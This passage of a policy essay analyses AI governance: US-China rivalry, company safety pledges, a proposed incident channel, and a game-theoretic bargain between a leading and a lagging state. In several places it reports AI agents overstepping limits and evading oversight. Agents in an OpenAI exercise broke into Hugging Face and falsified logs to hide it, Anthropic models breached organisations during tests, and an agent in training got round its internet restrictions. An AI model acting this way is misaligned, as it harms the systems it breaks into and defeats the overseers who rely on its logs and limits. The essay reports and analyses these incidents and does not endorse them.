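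These two arguments concern different rules. The rules on access to chips already have agencies, laws and companies behind them in both countries. Rules on incident reporting and testing new models have far fewer defenders, so whoever writes the first procedures may influence them for a long time. If imprinting occurs, it is more likely in a new office that runs the incident channel than in the US Commerce Department, which has controlled exports for decades.

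### Competitive habits, or fresh calculations?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Less than two and a half years later, in February 2026, it rewrote the policy so that it will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA by canceling grants, but no funder had that power over Anthropic's pledge.

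Competition clearly put pressure on Anthropic's pledge, but the company need not have changed it out of habit. A company that pauses alone is like a player who cooperates while the other defects, so it could make the same decision by weighing its current incentives. Habit would be a better explanation if Anthropic had a clear lead and inadequate safeguards but still did not pause.

Release dates are weaker evidence, because companies in any busy industry sometimes launch products in the same week. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later (9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026; AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). What a company does when it has a reason to wait is more informative. Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release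 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). If OpenAI has a habit of racing, it was not strong enough to force that release.

The United States has continued to tighten export controls while pursuing diplomacy with China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, and took effect on the day of the meeting. China threatened countermeasures. Bessent's department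 helped draft the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent had also worked on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials before the September summit, so some of the same people are involved in both competition and cooperation.

The American refusal to slow down does not look like a habit either. The British railway memorandum of 1903 never mentioned restraint, whereas Trump heard the case for slowing down and rejected it. His administration also cites a present interest. Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government in the lead could reach that conclusion without any history of rivalry.

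### Pledges, reports and the White House accord

An accident has so far done the most to increase the capacity for cooperation. In July 2026 an OpenAI safety exercise failed to contain a group of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In August OpenAI and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack (Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

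Competitors and governments can learn from these reports how such failures happen. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source, so the case does not show that a company would reveal a failure nobody else had noticed.

An employees' letter of July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The similar titles suggest that some staff supported the idea before the heads of two companies endorsed it, though they don't show that the letter influenced them. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*,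 2026). A company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it could lose customers if it slowed down alone.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

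| Measure | What the parties announced or did | What would make it a lasting procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic's commitment and OpenAI's promise to match it | Guaranteed access, a right to publish, and a rule for what follows a bad result |
| White House accord | Promises of controls, audits and board oversight | A common audit standard and a penalty for failing |
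| US-China incident channel | An agreement to establish it | A shared definition of an incident, trained staff and regular tests |
| Incident reports | Published reports on the July attack | A duty to report, including failures that outsiders have not noticed |

Of the four measures, only the incident reports had produced finished work when they were announced. The other three could still build capacity, as the Soviet-American arms treaties did, even if the signatories' motives were selfish. A company that accepts an auditor only to avoid a stricter law still has to decide which records the auditor may see, and its staff learn how to answer the auditor's questions.

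The accord could also hinder stronger rules, as the weak 1972 ban on biological weapons may have done in 2001. Companies may cite it to oppose a binding law. We would have evidence of this if legislators who had favoured a law dropped it and privately gave the accord as their reason.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A working channel would first need institutions inside each country. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that both governments would have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Technical staff would have to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack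 that shuts down a hospital.

The reporting threshold also affects how much practice officials get. If only one incident a year is serious enough to report, a diplomat who stays for three years will handle three. With a lower threshold, the staff would get to know each other, but they might miss an important report among the many they received. Regular test messages could provide practice without real incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis occurs. This cooperative habit, the counterpart of a competitive one, would be most useful when an official has only minutes to decide whether to call.

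The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, less than seven weeks after the announcement, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. The hotline between Washington and Moscow began working about ten weeks after the agreement of June 1963, and it needed only cables, machines and translators, so the AI channel was not yet late by that standard. It would be more worrying if the channel opened without an agreed definition of an incident.

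Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and suggests that the norm can survive a change of American president. But Xinhua, the Chinese government news agency, described Xi's position more generally. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which doesn't commit either military to anything specific.

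A rule about human involvement would also be hard to check. An officer who has two seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved in the decision but may have no real influence on it. Outsiders could watch the weapon for years without learning whether the officer's approval affects the choice of target. Governments can adopt such a norm quickly because it requires little of them, so adopting it is weak evidence that they would accept inspectors.

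### Whether the incidents changed goals or only methods

After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It started its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The September failure shows that OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem, whatever it had learned from July.

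Both pauses fit simple learning, a change of means but not of goals. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Complex learning would require a change of goals, such as deciding that being first to build a more powerful system is not worth the danger. Amodei's essay comes closest to this, but Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after he published it. The two actions are consistent if he believes that everyone should slow down but that a company slowing down alone would achieve little, in which case he is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

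Immediate incentives could also explain OpenAI's conduct without any learning. By September it faced a US Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and another public failure would have been costly. Three later observations would help to separate the explanations:

- If OpenAI learned something, its new controls should outlast the inquiry and the departure of the people who introduced them.
- If it only responded to pressure, it should relax them when attention moves elsewhere, even if agents still behave in the same way.
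- If the whole industry learned, companies that had no such incident should adopt similar controls.

Governments seem to have changed even less. Before the September summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). An incident channel fits that aim because neither country has to slow down to use one. The July attack gave officials an example of how the channel might be used. But it was unlike the Cuban missile crisis, because an American company's agents had attacked another company and the two governments had not come close to war.

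### When a leader and a laggard can make a bargain

If neither country will stop developing AI, the leading country might still share some of its technology in return for the other giving up pursuit of the most powerful kind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models this bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar one, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

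In the model, one state begins a certain number of discoveries ahead of the other. The main assumptions are:

1. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and yields a discovery with probability ν.
2. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knows has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period and the loser pays κ.
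3. An ordinary discovery is worth α per period. A state that alone has it receives all of that value, but if both have it, each receives half.
4. Research by either state may cause an accident that harms both. Discoveries that the leader shares carry no such risk, because it has already tested them.

Under the bargain, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same, and the laggard does no research. If either side breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

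In one of Stafford and Trager's examples (ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1, κ = 4), each period of research by one state causes each side 0.25 in expected accident damage. If the laggard stays out, it saves its research cost of 1, and each side avoids 0.25 in expected damage. The leader gives up 0.45 per period for every discovery it shares, but winning the final breakthrough instead of losing it is worth 5 per period, because the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4. These assumptions determine the laggard's chances of winning a race.

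| Size of the gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Would the laggard accept the deal? | Would the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | about 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | about 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | about 17% | Yes | No |

In Stafford and Trager's model, a嫌laggard can agree to give up its chance of winning if the leader keeps sharing with it. Both sides prefer this bargain only when the laggard is two discoveries behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up, and a leader three discoveries ahead would rather accept a small risk of losing than keep sharing. This result depends on the payoffs. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard drops out without a bargain, and if they are worth a great deal, no gap allows one.

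High stakes can make cooperation easier, because the leader will share its discoveries only if it expects to lose enough by racing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, no bargain works at any gap. At a gap of 2, the leader has a 24% chance of losing. With the lower penalty, its expected loss per period after the breakthrough is about 0.5, compared with 1.2 when the penalty is 4, so it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

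Paying a laggard to stay out of a technology race sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays but shares nothing, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this, so it returns to the race while it still has a chance. The leader expects that in turn, so the arrangement may never begin. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise.

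Stafford and Trager also find that some bargains survive when one side can't observe the other. A laggard might research in secret, but it would risk an accident that reveals the work, and it receives the leader's older discoveries anyway. If the leader might hide its progress, the two can agree on a transfer every few periods instead of after each discovery. Stafford and Trager tested these problems separately, so they did not show that a deal would hold if neither side could watch the other.

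### The gap between the United States and China

In this model, early competition affects later cooperation mainly through the gap it leaves between the competitors. But when the gap is 2, either a bargain or an all-out race is possible. Expectations therefore matter, as in the stag hunt, and a history of cheating could prevent the bargain. At the other two gaps, a better history would not help.

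The present gap is hard to measure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. That resembles a gap of 1, at which the laggard refuses. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, which resembles a gap of 3, at which the leader refuses. Both could be right, since China may be close in AI and far behind in chips. The gap in the model depends on each side's chance of reaching the decisive breakthrough.

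Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as a form of sharing. According to Head Topics, Trump suggested in November that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Like the leader in the model, the United States would share older technology and keep the newest. But a sale does not require China to give up any research in return, so it is trade rather than a bargain about restraint.

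The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the model some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban transfers of nuclear weapons, but several countries that could have built their own objected to a permanent division between those with the weapons and those without. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango rejects this reading, because the United States had not committed itself to helping states that joined and was willing to help some that did not. They also cite evidence that civilian assistance made some countries more likely to seek weapons. Alliances and security guarantees gave many governments another reason to sign.

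A deal between two leading states could also be bad for everyone else. It might slow useful discoveries, or let the leader continue research that other countries would prefer to ban. The model measures only the welfare of the two competitors. Stafford and Trager say that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous research.

### What the older technologies can teach about AI

In a comparison for RAND, Vermeer examines which features of each older technology made a particular form of governance workable, without choosing a single model for AI.

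| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entry for military uses of genetic engineering is "No", which describes policy at the time of Asilomar. But the Soviet Union was creating Biopreparat in those years, so the entry reflects what the scientists discussed better than what governments were doing.

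Vermeer concludes that an agency like the IAEA might suit AI if the technology is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If the risks are small, looser arrangements like those for the internet may be enough. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests the governance of genetic engineering as a model. He warns against relying on controls over software, which failed to stop the spread of encryption. In each case, he expects rules to last only if governments and companies agree on what they are trying to prevent.

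He also notes that many signers of a 2023 appeal to pause AI research ignored it. He thought a moratorium might fare better after an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks. The incidents of 2026 led one company to pause and two to promise outside evaluators, but they only partly test this idea, because an attack on a website is far less frightening than the destruction of a city.

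*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of 43 works, reaches a more favourable conclusion about comparing AI with nuclear technology. It finds that researchers can take concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history and learn from its failed policies, and that this history makes ambitious proposals seem worth discussing, even where the technologies differ. One lesson from the Baruch Plan is that rivals are unlikely to accept rules that preserve one country's lead. However, the review included only works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so it leaves out researchers who thought the comparison too weak to pursue and can't show how often the comparison misleads people.

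Governments controlled the first nuclear weapons, but private companies build the most advanced AI and sell access to it. If the US government promised to share a discovery with China, it might first have to obtain that discovery from a company that considers it a trade secret. Stafford and Trager assume that a state can direct its companies' technology through tools such as export controls. This assumption is more realistic for chips than for ideas that researchers carry from one employer to another.

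AI also develops faster than diplomats usually work. The review suggests that the most relevant historical comparison may change before researchers have finished studying the previous one. But in Stafford and Trager's model, frequent discoveries can make a bargain to share technology more attractive, provided the decisive breakthrough is still far away. If it is close, the laggard has little time to benefit from what the leader shares, and both have more reason to race.

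The hardest problem may be that trained AI models are files, which can be copied. A country that steals a bomb design still has to produce uranium or plutonium, but a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. Several researchers in the review therefore propose controlling chips, which governments can count and track more easily than software. The thief would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than its owner used to train it. A theft could also suddenly close the gap between two rivals, and a laggard that had been willing to accept a bargain might then prefer to race.
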